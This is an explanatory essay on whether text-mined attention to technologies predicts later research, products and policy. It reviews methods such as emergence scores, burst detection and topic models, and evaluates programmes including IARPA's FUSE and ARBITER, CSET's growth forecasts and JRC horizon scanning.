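# Does text-mined attention predict later AI technology and policy?

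## What is measured and what counts as a successful prediction

Text mining uses software to extract counts, topics and relations from large bodies of text, such as research papers, patents, newspapers and parliamentary records. Companies, research funders and governments use it for horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. The idea is that people usually write about a technology before they sell it and argue about it before they legislate, so changes in what they write may come before changes in what they build or enact.

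Salience is the amount of attention a subject receives in a body of text. Suppose that 200 papers mention federated learning, a way of training an AI model on data that stays on many separate devices, and that a year later 600 do. From this rise in salience, an investor might predict new products, while a ministry official might predict a law on who may train on whose data. Both are predicting events outside the text, but different ones. Counting mentions is easier than showing that the rise is a leading indicator of either event, which requires that it come before the event and improve forecasts of it beyond what simple baselines give.

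### Counts and shares of mentions

An analyst counts mentions by choosing a term and a collection of documents, then recording how many of the documents contain the term each year. Raw counts rise whenever the collection grows, so most analysts divide by the total number of documents. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) found in *What Is an Emerging Technology?* that publications with "emerging technologies" or a variant in the title grew by an average of 12.5% a year between 1980 and 2013. But Scopus, the database they searched, grew by 4.9% a year, so the share of publications with such titles grew by about 7% a year.

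*BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracks research directions in AI by dividing the number of papers on a direction by the number on its parent topic. It excludes survey papers, since one survey touches dozens of directions. For the final year, it counts papers that cite the direction's early work instead of matching words. Researchers often rename a direction as it matures, so a word count would show it fading even though the work continues.

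The most common words are also the least informative about what is new. In *Evaluating technological emergence using text analytics*, Ranaei, Suominen and colleagues listed the words whose use rose most from year to year in about 11,000 papers on flash memory. Plain counts produced mostly "memory", "flash" and "voltage". When they applied TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in some documents and rare in the rest, specific materials and new memory types moved to the top. The top words also changed a good deal from one year to the next, which made the researchers doubt the method's stability.

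### Co-occurrence networks

A co-occurrence network records which concepts appear in the same documents. Each concept is a node, and two nodes are linked if at least one document mentions both. The link's weight is the number of documents that do. An analyst builds one network per year and compares them, looking for new links, links that gain weight quickly, or new clusters. Science4Cast, a forecasting contest on AI research, asked entrants to predict which unlinked concepts would later be linked.

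Networks are attractive because they might show a subject forming before it has a name to count. *Early Detection of Research Trends* (Salatino, 2018) found that before a new topic appeared in computer science, the older areas it would draw on were already appearing together at an increasing rate. Salatino's system searches for clusters with that pattern, and it outperformed four alternatives on 1,408 topics that first appeared between 2000 and 2011. New clusters alone are weaker evidence. Rotolo and colleagues report that these networks shift so much that an analyst seldom finds the same cluster a year later, so a large proportion of clusters will always look new.

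### Detecting emergence

Topic emergence is the appearance and rapid growth of a new subject in a body of text. The crudest detector is a growth threshold. The Emergence Score that Ranaei and colleagues tested accepts a term only if it appears in at least seven records over at least three years, appears in at least twice as many records in the recent period as in the base period, and is used by more than one group of authors.

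Burst detection comes from Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, who wanted a better way to organise a large archive of personal e-mail. In its simplest form the method treats a stream of documents as switching between a low state, with long gaps between arrivals, and a high state, with short ones. The algorithm looks for the sequence of states with the lowest total cost:

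cost = *b* · ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) + Σ −ln *f*(*x*)

Here *b* is the number of switches, *p* the assumed probability of a switch, *x* each gap between documents, and *f* the distribution of gaps expected in the current state. The first term penalises switching and the second penalises a poor fit. A higher penalty on switching makes the algorithm ignore short bursts and keep long ones. The formula marks bursts that have already begun and does not forecast new ones.

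Topic models need no list of terms. The most common one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats every document as a mixture of topics and every topic as a set of words with probabilities, and estimates both from the text. The analyst then adds up each topic's share by year. Ranaei and colleagues obtained eight topics from papers about light-emitting diodes (LEDs). Two of the topics, including organic LEDs, gained in relative importance. *A Statistical Framework for Detecting Emergent Narratives in Longitudinal Text Corpora* (2026) adds a statistical trend test to separate lasting rises from fluctuations. The analyst has to choose the number of topics beforehand, however, and a different number gives different shares.

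### What "emerging" means

Rotolo and colleagues read twelve studies that define emerging technologies and drew out five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence (the field holds together and keeps an identity), prominent impact, and uncertainty about what the technology will become. Nine of the twelve studies include impact, but only three include growth and two include novelty. Yet researchers who measure science through its publications have mostly measured growth and novelty, and have tended to take impact for granted. A count can therefore show that a topic is emerging in a literature without showing whether a technology is emerging in the world.

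Growth is also a late sign of emergence. They argue that a technology is most novel in its earliest phase, when growth is slow or has not begun, so there are few publications to count. They conclude that these techniques work better in hindsight than in the present, and warn that an apparent emergence may be an artefact of the analyst's thresholds and time windows.

A weak signal is an early, sparse sign of a possible change, easily lost among noise. Zve, Bourgne and Ganascia (2026), in *Predicting Emerging Topics from Outliers*, describe weak signals as observations whose significance becomes clear only in retrospect. Zhou and colleagues make hindsight part of the definition by counting a direction only if it began with little attention and its frequency in 2024 reached at least 1.2 times its earlier peak. That makes sense for testing whether software can recover the known forerunners of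 a mature field, but it can't show how many equally faint directions faded, because the definition excludes them.

### Six kinds of outcome

"The prediction came true" can mean at least six things, which form a rough ladder:

1. More text: mentions of the subject go on rising.
2. More research: more people, projects and grants go into it.
3. A working capability: something does in practice what the papers describe.
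4. Commercial spread: firms and customers adopt it.
5. Official attention: it reaches the policy agenda, the set of issues to which officials and legislators are paying serious attention.
6. Enacted law: a legislature passes binding rules.

The order isn't strict. Legislators can debate a machine before anyone has made it work, and not every technology starts with new science. Rotolo and colleagues point out that smartphones needed no major scientific advance because most of their components already existed. A forecaster waiting for a surge in scientific papers could therefore have missed them.

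Many tests set a low standard for success, requiring only that papers on a topic appear or increase. Salatino's evaluation counted a new topic as having emerged once it appeared in five papers. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, uses a stricter criterion for topics in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. A topic's yearly volume must triple within three years and reach 100 records. Gracia states that this measures growth in a literature, and that a topic that is merely fashionable can meet the criterion.

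The conditions that produce papers on a subject differ from those that produce a successful drug, product or law. Papers need interested authors and editors, and an unsolved problem can hold their interest for decades. A drug has to work in patients, a product has to be reliable at an acceptable price, and a bill needs a majority. Gracia tested whether a strong early rise in papers predicted a drug's success, using 125 molecules, of which 16 had failed and 109 had survived. The strength of the rise separated the two groups no better than chance. With only 16 failures the estimate is rough, but it gives no sign that a strong early rise marks a good drug. Timing can also be hard to predict. Soon after flash memory was invented, several publications forecast rapid adoption, but Ranaei and colleagues recount that reliability problems then kept its market small. Flash memory did eventually come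 to dominate the market, though later than forecast.

### A fair test

Anyone who flags enough topics will have some famous successes to show. Gracia surveyed public sources in September 2026 and found no commercial provider or public foresight programme that publishes an evaluation of its own past lists. Such evaluations are slightly more common in academic work. *Forecasting technical emergence* (Zhang, Porter and colleagues, 2019) introduces sixteen papers on the subject and singles out one for checking earlier forecasts about a type of solar cell.

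A fair test fixes the prediction in advance. Gracia's protocol sets the date, the full set of candidate topics, the rule for success, and the comparison with chance before anyone can know the outcome. Each year's list has exactly twenty topics, so nobody can extend it until it contains a hit, and a timestamped cryptographic fingerprint prevents later edits. The protocol is useful whether or not the predictions succeed. Gracia has a financial interest in the company that sells the detector's lists, and the detector's specification is secret. The detector's headline score, 85 successes in 120 places, comes from past years whose outcomes the developer knew. The first results for predictions made in advance are due in 2029.

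The test must also be out of sample, meaning that it uses data that played no part in designing or fitting the method. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), for example, sets its thresholds on data from 2017 to 2021 and keeps later years for the test. It is easy to miss when later information leaks into a method. Gracia acknowledges approving one revision of the detector on data running to 2025, so its topic picks for 2021 benefited from knowledge of how the COVID-19 literature later declined. The revision did far worse when rerun without the later data. The archive itself can also leak later information because indexers add new subject headings to old papers, as with a heading created in 2019 that now appears on articles from 2006.

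Judging a prediction also requires a base rate, the share of all candidates for which the outcome occurs whether or not anyone flagged them. In Gracia's data, 1.4% of all tracked topics met the rule for success, compared with about 22% of the detector's own preselected candidates. The detector's list, with 71% successes, is therefore fifty times better than chance when compared with all topics and three times better when compared with the preselected candidates. The larger figure measures the performance of the whole system, while the smaller measures only how well it chose among candidates it had already screened.

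Chance is easy to beat, though, so any more elaborate method should also have to beat a momentum baseline, which forecasts that topics that have been growing will keep growing. Gracia ran burst detection on all tracked topics, as well as a version of this baseline that ranks them by recent growth alone.

| Method, 120 places | Tripled and reached 100 records | Fell by 30% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.8 | 10.3 |
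| Recent growth alone | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection | 45 | 10 |

Selecting by recent growth finds twelve times as many successes as chance, so a method that beats chance may be using only recent growth. Selecting this way also picks more than four times as many collapses as chance, which a score based only on successes would not show.

Last, the test needs a stated lead time, the interval between the signal and the outcome. Gracia's opening case is sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug that US regulators approved in December 2013. The detector, run retrospectively on older papers, dates the rise of the topic to July 2011, 29 months before approval, when only eight records mentioned the molecule, all under a code name. Other reasonable ways of dating the rise give leads as short as seven months, and Gracia acknowledges that the case was chosen because it was famous.

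### Scoring 100 topics

In an invented example, an analyst follows 100 topics and flags 20 of them at the start. Three years later, 10 of the 100 have taken off, so the base rate is 10%.

| | Took off | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged topics that took off, here 6 of 20, or 30%. Recall is the share of topics that took off that the analyst had flagged, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Flagging all 100 topics would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to the base rate of 10%, so neither figure means much without the other. Suppose the 20 fastest-growing topics of the previous year include 5 that took off. The momentum baseline then has a precision of 25%, and the analyst's extra work has identified only one more correct topic than the baseline.

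If recall and the false-alarm rate (14 in 90) stay the same, precision falls steeply as the outcome gets rarer. In a field where 1.4% of topics succeed, as in Gracia's full data, only about 5% of the flagged topics would succeed.

Many papers report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number (their harmonic mean, 0.40 here), but F1 scores are hard to compare between studies. Zve and colleagues took news articles that fitted no existing topic and used information available on the day of publication to predict which would later become part of a new topic. They trained on earlier articles, tested on later ones, and reached an F1 of 0.76 to 0.80. However, they excluded articles from the test when their eleven language models did not agree enough about the outcome, and a user working in real time could not know which articles to exclude. Zhou and colleagues asked AI systems to name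 the forerunners of mature topics from scratch, and the best system scored 10.1%, or 0.101 on the same scale.

AUC measures the quality of a whole ranking without needing a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case ranks above a randomly chosen false one, and 0.5 is chance. If 10 topics took off and 90 did not, there are 900 such pairs, and an analyst whose ranking puts 720 of them in the right order has an AUC of 0.80. A ranking with that AUC can still produce the 14 false alarms in 20 shown above. Gracia's drug test had an AUC of 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.646.

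Granger causality concerns series over time. For one of the 100 topics, let *y* be the monthly number of parliamentary questions and *x* the monthly number of newspaper articles. The analyst first predicts *y* from its own past, then adds the past of *x*:

*y*(t) = Σ *α*(k) · *y*(t − k) + Σ *γ*(k) · *x*(t − k) + error

If the *γ* terms together reduce the error by more than chance would explain, news "Granger-causes" questions. The name overstates the result, as Granger acknowledged, according to *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023). *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) calls the result "predictive precedence, not proven causation" and warns that choosing the best-looking lag *k* afterwards makes it seem stronger than it is. Testing all 100 topics at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five passes even if news never helped predict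 questions. The ordinary version of the test also fits and tests the model on the same years, so a pass does not demonstrate out-of-sample forecasting.

### Three ways a signal can mislead

Text-mined attention may follow an event instead of preceding it. Newspapers wrote about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, because OpenAI had released it, but a yearly count puts the release and the coverage in the same year and so doesn't show which came first. Official labels lag much more. Gracia dates the start of the rise of spatial transcriptomics, a way of mapping gene activity within tissue, to December 2018. PubMed's official vocabulary added a heading for it in January 2026, so counting headings would have detected its emergence seven years late.

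The signal and the outcome may also share a cause. If one large research programme funds papers this year and patents three years later, the papers will seem to predict the patents. Funding often does come first. Gracia compared 63 successful topics on the detector's lists with the grant records of the US National Institutes of Health. For 56 of them, a grant had named the topic before the detector listed it, by a median of nearly five years. No one checked the automatic matching by hand, so the exact lead is uncertain. A shared cause doesn't harm a forecast while the link holds, but it does when the funding stops or when someone tries to get more patents by encouraging more papers. *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) describes a multivariate Granger test that also includes the past values of other series, but this only accounts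 for causes that someone recorded.

Attention can help cause the outcome it is used to predict. It attracts funding, which pays for research, which produces more text. Rotolo and colleagues draw on sociologists who study expectations: people who know that expectations influence funding have a reason to raise them. Nanotechnology's promoters, for example, had a reason to present varied materials research as a single field, because governments had to believe it was one before they would fund it. Publicity for the Segway scooter claimed that it would change walking. A forecast based on this kind of hype can correctly predict more research without indicating whether the technology works. Finding out would require comparing the technology with others that drew similar attention and came to nothing, but Rotolo and colleagues found that studies of emergence often have no such comparison group.

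## The US intelligence programme to spot emerging technologies from papers and patents

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) programme from 2011 to 2017. IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* sets out the premise that technologies leave discernible traces in public papers and patents as they emerge. Software that could find those traces would help analysts decide which unfamiliar subjects were worth their time. IARPA planned to test the software on technologies that failed as well as ones that succeeded.

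### What the managers promised

Murdick (2010), the programme's manager, presented the plan to prospective contractors in *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition*. At the time, analysts took months to assess a single technical area, often from about 10,000 records without full text. FUSE was to process the full text of tens of millions of documents and reassess every technical area each month, using no more than 24 hours of computing. There were about 55 million publications and 6 million patents in English, plus 8 million patents in Japanese and 2 million in Chinese.

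The output would be a ranked queue of technical areas, with evidence that an analyst could check. Murdick's target was for experts to judge more than 80% of the areas at the top of the queue worth reviewing. IARPA would supply case histories, including negative ones, as the standard of truth. One of Murdick's examples was DNA microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once and went from a patent application in 1989 to a commercial chip in 1994. Porter, Garner and colleagues, who took part in FUSE, recall cold fusion as a counterexample in *Emergence Scoring to Identify Frontier R&D Topics and Key Players*, because it lacked the persistence of a real emerging technology.

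*A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) reports that the programme's main difficulty was measuring success. The programme tried comparing ranked groups of documents with expert opinion, and ranked terms with how often people later used them. Small counts distorted growth rates, and information from later years leaked into the training data. After consulting likely users, the managers settled on a rule of thumb that a system would be minimally useful if its list of terms expected to become prominent reached 33% precision and 50% recall.

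This benchmark looks far more modest than the original 80%, but the two figures measure different things. An expert who judges an area worth reviewing can consider whether anything in it works. FUSE set out to detect new capabilities, but its agreed benchmark measured prominence, which rises when more documents contain a term. Porter and colleagues concede that both FUSE and their own later work were "probably tracking prominence rather than emergence of ideas".

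### ARBITER, step by step

Four teams built systems for FUSE. BAE Systems, a defence contractor, built one called ARBITER. *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, by Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, describes how ARBITER forecast the use of terms in patents.

The software starts by extracting technical terms from US and Chinese patents, looking for noun phrases that are frequent in one field and rare in general writing. It also extracts inventors, patent owners, citations and some of the relations expressed in sentences. A phrase such as "we used X for" is evidence that people already use X, and a sentence listing what a device contains shows that those items are its components.

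ARBITER calculates over 200 indicators from this material. Some measure a term's momentum, such as the number of patents, inventors or companies using it each year. Others cover the term's maturity and novelty, the citations its patents receive, or its inventors' past success. Most indicators are yearly series, so the software reduces each to a slope, an average growth rate or a total for the latest three years.

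A Bayesian network then turns the indicators into a forecast. It learns from past terms how often each indicator value goes with each level of later growth, and combines the evidence by Bayes' rule:

*P*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *P*(*y*) · Π *P*(*x*(i) | *y*, *z*(i))

Here *y* is the term's future prominence, meaning the rise in its use three years later, *x*(i) is the value of indicator *i*, and *z*(i) is another indicator that the network may link it to. Growth in inventors and growth in patents usually go together, and a network without links would count them as independent evidence. A complete network has 30 to 50 indicators. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, chooses the indicators, the links and the cut-off for calling a rise a surge.

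On English patents, ARBITER reached an average recall of 0.49 and apparently a precision of 0.52. The published sentence labels both numbers as recall, but the matching results for Chinese patents are a recall of 0.47 and a precision of 0.61. If 0.52 is the precision for English patents, then precision was well above the FUSE benchmark and recall was just below it.

Babko-Malaya and colleagues think precision was higher in Chinese because a larger share of Chinese terms surged. If so, the higher precision doesn't mean ARBITER was better at predicting which Chinese terms would surge. They don't report the share that surged in either language, so the scores don't show how much better than chance ARBITER did. They tuned the system by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back a tenth of the cases, and report no separate test on later years.

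### How much the other indicators added

The researchers also tested each indicator separately on English computer-science patents. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. They then recalculated the correlations for the other indicators, controlling for how often patents had already used the term.

| Indicator | Correlation with later growth | After allowing for past use |
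|---|---|---|
| Patents using the term each year | 0.50 | – |
| Statements that the term is useful or in use | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Maturity of the technology | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Contrasts with other work | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Citations to documents about the term | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Inventor's citation record (Hirsch index) | 0.19 | −0.07 |

Momentum was clearly the strongest class of indicator. The best indicator outside that class had a correlation of 0.20 after controlling for past use, so it explained about 4% of the remaining variation in rank. The two citation measures added nothing beyond past use, which suggests that they had mostly identified terms that were already common.

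Several weak indicators can still be useful together. Babko-Malaya and colleagues note that the tuning procedure kept selecting document and inventor indicators, and take this as a sign that no other indicators could replace them. But they don't report how the network scored with momentum indicators alone. That comparison would have shown how much ARBITER's language processing improved the predictions. Without it, a simple count of patents per term might predict about as well.

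The indicators were also better at predicting whether use of a term would rise than by how much. The slope of yearly patent counts correlated at 0.53 with whether use rose, but only at 0.22 with the size of the rise among terms that did. Three-year forecasts did better than one-year or two-year ones, perhaps because the longer interval smooths out yearly noise.

ARBITER's forecasts for ten computing terms, from 2007 to 2010, reflect its reliance on past use. It gave "RFID antenna" the highest forecast, 0.60, "instant messaging" 0.47, and robotics, speech recognition and several others about 0.3. "Quantum computing" got zero, meaning stable or falling use, because few patents had used the phrase by 2007 and ARBITER had little past use to extrapolate from. Yet quantum computing ranked first of the ten on another indicator, the number of inventors using the term to describe an invention. Babko-Malaya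 and colleagues don't say how any of the ten forecasts turned out.

### The emergence score

ARBITER needed entire databases, but Porter and colleagues wanted an emergence score that an analyst could calculate from a few thousand abstracts in one field. They built it around four criteria taken from FUSE: novelty, persistence, community and growth. It covers ten years, split into a three-year base period and a seven-year active period. Ranaei and colleagues' test, described earlier, used most of the score's rules for admitting terms. A term also fails if it appears in 15% or more of the base-period records, because it is then too common to be new.

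Terms that pass receive a score that combines three trends within the active period:

score = 2*A* + *R* + *S*

*A* = (*n*5 + *n*6 + *n*7)/(√*N*5 + √*N*6 + √*N*7) − (*n*1 + *n*2 + *n*3)/(√*N*1 + √*N*2 + √*N*3)

*R* = 10 · [(*n*6 + *n*7)/(√*N*6 + √*N*7) − (*n*4 + *n*5)/(√*N*4 + √*N*5)]

*S* = 10 · (*n*7/√*N*7 − *n*4/√*N*4)/3

Here *n*1 to *n*7 are the numbers of records containing the term in each active year, and *N*1 to *N*7 are the numbers of all records in the field. Suppose a field produces 900 records every year, so the square root of each *N* is 30, and a term appears in 3, 3, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 of them in successive years. Then *A* is 0.3, *R* is 2 and *S* is 1, for a score of 3.6. Porter and colleagues call a term emergent if it scores above 1.77, the square root of pi, which they chose because they wanted a threshold between 1.5 and 2. In this example *R* and *S*, which cover only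 the last four years, contribute 3.0 of the 3.6 points, so the score mostly measures recent growth among terms that have already passed a filter.

To test it, they compared how often high-scoring and low-scoring terms appeared in the following three years. In research on big data, terms scoring above 2 averaged 209 records and those below zero averaged 16. But the high-scoring terms had already been far more common before then. The percentages below, calculated from the published averages, compare each group's average with its average in the previous three years.

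| Field | Terms scoring above 2 | Change | Terms scoring below 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big data | 120.9 → 208.7 | +73% | 10.7 → 16.0 | +50% |
| Dye-sensitised solar cells | 48.2 → 149.7 | +211% | 14.5 → 37.1 | +156% |
| Non-linear programming | 13.8 → 15.8 | +14% | 3.5 → 4.7 | +34% |

High-scoring terms grew faster in the first two fields, though by much less than the gap between 209 and 16 suggests. In non-linear programming, a slow-growing area of applied mathematics, they grew more slowly than terms with negative scores. Rare terms need only one or two extra records for a large percentage rise, so this reversal isn't strong evidence against the score. But it does show that a method can easily pass a test of later prominence by selecting terms that are already prominent.

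Liu and Porter (2020), in *A 3-dimensional Analysis for Evaluating Technology Emergence Indicators*, revised the score to require that a term grow 1.5 times as fast as its field and to exclude very common phrases. For a harder test, they flagged terms in data from 2003 to 2012 and followed them to 2015. In nano-enabled drug delivery, 93% of flagged terms appeared in more records than in the previous three years, but only 57% gained as a share of the field. The corresponding figures were 83% and 53% for dye-sensitised solar cells, and 57% and 39% for non-linear programming. Much of the apparent success therefore came from the growth of the fields. Liu and Porter don't give the share of unflagged terms that gained, so there is no base rate for comparison.

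Liu and Porter found that flagged topics drew proportionally more new authors than the rest of each field. In non-linear programming, the number of newcomers to flagged topics equalled 63% of the number of authors who had already worked on them, compared with 42% for other topics. But Liu and Porter concede that extrapolating growth rates alone would probably pick out much the same accelerating topics. They defend the score as a way to reduce a huge, messy list of terms to one an expert can read. That is a reasonable use, although the top of the revised lists still includes "production" and "proposed algorithm".

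### Thirteen teams and synthetic biology

The score's designers then invited others to outperform it. *Contest* (Porter, Youtie and colleagues, 2018), which Murdick co-wrote, announced a competition to predict which topics in synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms with new functions, would be especially active over the next two years. *Measuring tech emergence* (Porter, Chiavetta and Newman, 2020) reports that 13 teams took part and used at least 19 methods, including text clustering and the analysis of citations and researcher networks.

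Each team received ten years of abstracts and had nine days to submit about ten ranked terms. Under the rules in VPInstitute's *Measuring Tech Emergence CONTEST*, the judges divided the number of records containing each term in the two years after the data ended by the number in the last two years of the data. They favoured terms with high ratios but also substantial counts, since a term that goes from one record to five has a ratio of 5 but is of little importance. They also considered which terms seemed meaningful to them, and deliberately used no exact formula.

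A team led by Jin Mao of Wuhan University won, and one led by Shuo Xu of Beijing University of Technology came second. VPInstitute's announcement of the result, *Measuring Tech Emergence*, says several entrants did "rather well" but gives no scores, no momentum baseline and no figure for how much the thirteen lists overlapped. If most teams named the same terms, a signal common to all the methods, probably recent growth, would explain more of their success than the choice of method.

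The contest also differed from a forecast because nearly all of the two "future" years must have passed before the teams submitted their lists. They submitted them on 1 May 2019, and VPInstitute announced the winners eight weeks later, on 28 June. The organisers withheld the later records, but anyone who followed synthetic biology could have known which subjects had become popular, and some teams added outside data to the abstracts.

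### Growth forecasts at Georgetown

Murdick later moved to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, which funded his study with Klavans and Boyack. They grouped papers that cite one another instead of relying on terms, which avoids the problem of one subject having several names. Their first model sorted 38.7 million documents into 91,726 clusters. A cluster counted as growing exceptionally if its share of the world's publications rose by more than 8% a year, measured from its previous peak to a point three years after the forecast.

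Of ten candidate indicators, four earned a place in the forecast:

score = 0.292 · *stage* + 0.473 · *recency* + 0.100 · *change in references* + 0.113 · *top journals*

*Stage* is highest when a cluster's share of publications peaks in the forecast year. *Recency* measures how new the cluster's papers are. *Change in references* measures whether they have begun to cite newer work than before, and *top journals* measures how many of them appear in 250 leading journals. All four are on standardised scales. The results below are for forecasts that used 2014 data and covered clusters with at least 20 papers that year.

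| Field | Base rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 5.7% | 45.9% | 68.3% |
| Computing | 5.3% | 42.9% | 64.5% |
| Biochemistry | 3.6% | 42.1% | 62.2% |
| Medicine | 2.1% | 35.4% | 51.3% |
| Sustainability | 3.7% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Politics, law and economics | 3.5% | 19.7% | 29.7% |

Six of the nine fields in the study met the FUSE benchmark. In computing, precision was 42.9%, about eight times the base rate. Eight of the ten highest-scoring computing clusters later grew exceptionally, led by the internet of things at 55% a year and software-defined networks at 46%. The other two, on monitoring household appliances and on the energy efficiency of mobile networks, fell far short of exceptional growth.

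These are the best results of any work descended from FUSE, but the test favoured the method somewhat. Klavans and colleagues set the number of forecasts at 1.5 times the number of clusters that actually grew exceptionally, which a real forecaster couldn't know. They also fitted the four weights to data from 2013 and 2014, so the 2014 results aren't out of sample. This probably inflated the results very little, because there were only four weights and more than 160,000 observations. A second model, built with data to 2018, also did well on 2014, but it grouped papers partly by using later citations.

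The data from Klavans and colleagues also allow a comparison with a simple rule that flags every cluster whose share of publications is at its peak. In 2013, the rule flagged 5,397 clusters, of which 967 grew exceptionally, a precision of 18%. Those 967 were 82% of all the clusters that grew exceptionally. Klavans and colleagues judge forecasts by the critical success index, which is used in weather forecasting and divides hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses. The FUSE benchmark corresponds to 25% on this index. The simple rule scores 17%, while the four-part score exceeded 25% in both 2013 and 2014. The extra indicators therefore seem to improve on a simple measure of momentum. Even so, Klavans and colleagues conclude that indicators based on publication trends predict growth best.

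The first model could not form new clusters after 2012, so it assigned every later paper to an existing one. It could forecast that a known community would grow, but it could not flag a subject that began in 2013 as a separate cluster. Klavans and colleagues also published forecasts from 2018 data. The top AI clusters in these forecasts included generative adversarial networks (paired models that learn to produce realistic images), image captioning and few-shot learning. They planned to score the forecasts once they had data through 2021.

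CSET has since turned its clusters into a public tool, the Map of Science, and makes cautious claims for it. Probasco and Schoeberl (2024), in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, write that "data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions". They used the map's nearly 87,000 clusters to find AI research relevant to the US Defense Department. They chose clusters that other clusters cited heavily and gave a list of no more than 20 to AI researchers who had worked with the department. They didn't use the map's predictions of extreme growth to choose clusters.

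The researchers found the list useful for discussion, but they had to read titles and abstracts to understand the clusters because the automatically extracted phrases served only as shorthand. They also noticed that the selection had left out some research. Probasco and Schoeberl conclude that their method will not reliably predict how people will apply new technologies, and they do not expect experts or AI alone to do better.

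The map's ordinary growth rating measures past growth by comparing clusters' proportions of recent papers. *Red-hot topics in AI research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), used it to find clusters in the top tenth for growth that had also gained at least 2,000 papers in five years. Only 39 of nearly 86,000 clusters qualified, and 21 of those were largely about AI, with large language models the most prominent topic. Few people in a field need software to notice a subject with 2,000 recent papers, though an official outside the field might.

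### SciCast, the companion forecasting market

While FUSE was running, IARPA also funded human forecasting through SciCast, a prediction market for science and technology that George Mason University ran from 2013 to 2015. Participants could raise or lower the current probability of an event, and those who had been accurate gained more influence over later forecasts. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* reports that SciCast had more than 10,000 participants and more than 700 questions.

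SciCast also used text mining, taking many of its questions from indicators in papers and patents, and IARPA lists BAE Systems, which developed ARBITER, among the contractors. But the questions were about events outside those documents. Participants estimated when someone would demonstrate a working graphene nano-antenna, what Google Glass would cost on general release, and whether a military research project would enter its third phase by June 2015. George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014) reports that, at the launch in January 2014, the market's estimate was a slightly over 50% chance that Amazon would deliver packages commercially by drone before the end of 2017.

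A single forecast near 50% can't be right or wrong, so accuracy has to be measured over many questions. IARPA reports that independent testers found SciCast better than existing accuracy benchmarks by "up to 40%". That is the largest margin, not the average, and IARPA's summary doesn't identify the benchmarks or compare SciCast with FUSE on the same questions. Such a comparison would have been hard, because a term such as "graphene antenna" can be prominent in patents for years before anyone builds a working one.

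## Horizon scanning by software, by experts and by language models

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, has compared software with human experts on the same subjects. It produces horizon scans for officials who design research programmes and regulation, using both expert panels and its own text-mining software, Tools for Innovation Monitoring (TIM).

### From documents to a ranked list

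A horizon scan starts with a question, a field and a future time frame. The team gathers material, sorts it, cuts a long list of candidates to a short one, and passes the result to people who can act on it. In *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) add a last stage of checking how earlier lists turned out, but report that few teams have tried it.

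The annual scan of threats and opportunities for nature conservation relies almost entirely on people. It uses a version of the Delphi method, in which people judge anonymously, discuss, and judge again. About 25 experts read papers, reports and websites for several months, and each anonymously submits two to five issues that seem new, plausible and potentially important worldwide. Everyone scores every issue, and the organisers keep about thirty. Each participant then looks into about five of these, usually outside their own specialism, because an outsider may have fewer preconceptions. After a workshop discussion they score the issues again, and the top 15 appear in a journal.

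Software can take over most of the reading. Javier, Masimore and colleagues (2022), in *A Bibliometric Horizon Scanning Methodology for Identifying Emerging Topics*, describe a scan by US Navy researchers and contractors that covered about 14 million publications, patents and grants from 2014 to 2018. They used LDA, the topic model described earlier, to sort the titles and abstracts into 10,000 topics. For each topic they fitted a curve of steady exponential growth to the yearly number of documents *N*:

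*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) · e^(*kt*)

annual growth in % = 100 · (e^*k* − 1)

A topic with a *k* of 0.3 grows by about 35% a year. Fitting the curve to all five years, instead of comparing only the first and last, makes one unusual year less likely to push a topic up the list. Ranking by growth also lets small topics rank as high as large ones. The fastest-growing area was deep learning for machine vision.

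LDA produces topics without labels, so analysts then read sample documents, labelled each topic, and set aside those that mixed unrelated subjects or consisted of administrative language or lists of colours. The ranking is the momentum baseline from the first section, so the scan adds only the sorting and the labels.

Wintle and colleagues report that experts asked for new issues tend to suggest important ones that are already well known. Software misses whatever is unpublished or behind a paywall, and a keyword search finds only what someone thought to look for.

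Software is more reliable when it monitors a known danger. Since 2006, the Australian government has used the International Biosecurity Intelligence System to gather news and web reports about animal and plant diseases. Registered users then promote or reject the reports. The system picked up a report that a British oyster farm with a herpes virus had earlier bought used equipment from an infected French farm. In response, Australia required all used aquaculture equipment to be decontaminated on arrival. This text signal led to a policy change, but the outbreak had already happened, and nobody had to forecast whether something new would work.

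### TIM and four expert panels

The JRC's comparison concerned technologies at a much earlier stage. Its aim was to help the Commission's research department find emerging technologies to design research programmes around (Moro, 2021, *Software performance in comparison with expert review*). Between 2016 and 2018, the JRC invited experts to review solar, wind, ocean and hydropower technology. The four panels named 50 emerging technologies, and each had one or more marker keywords, such as "perovskite" or "air injection".

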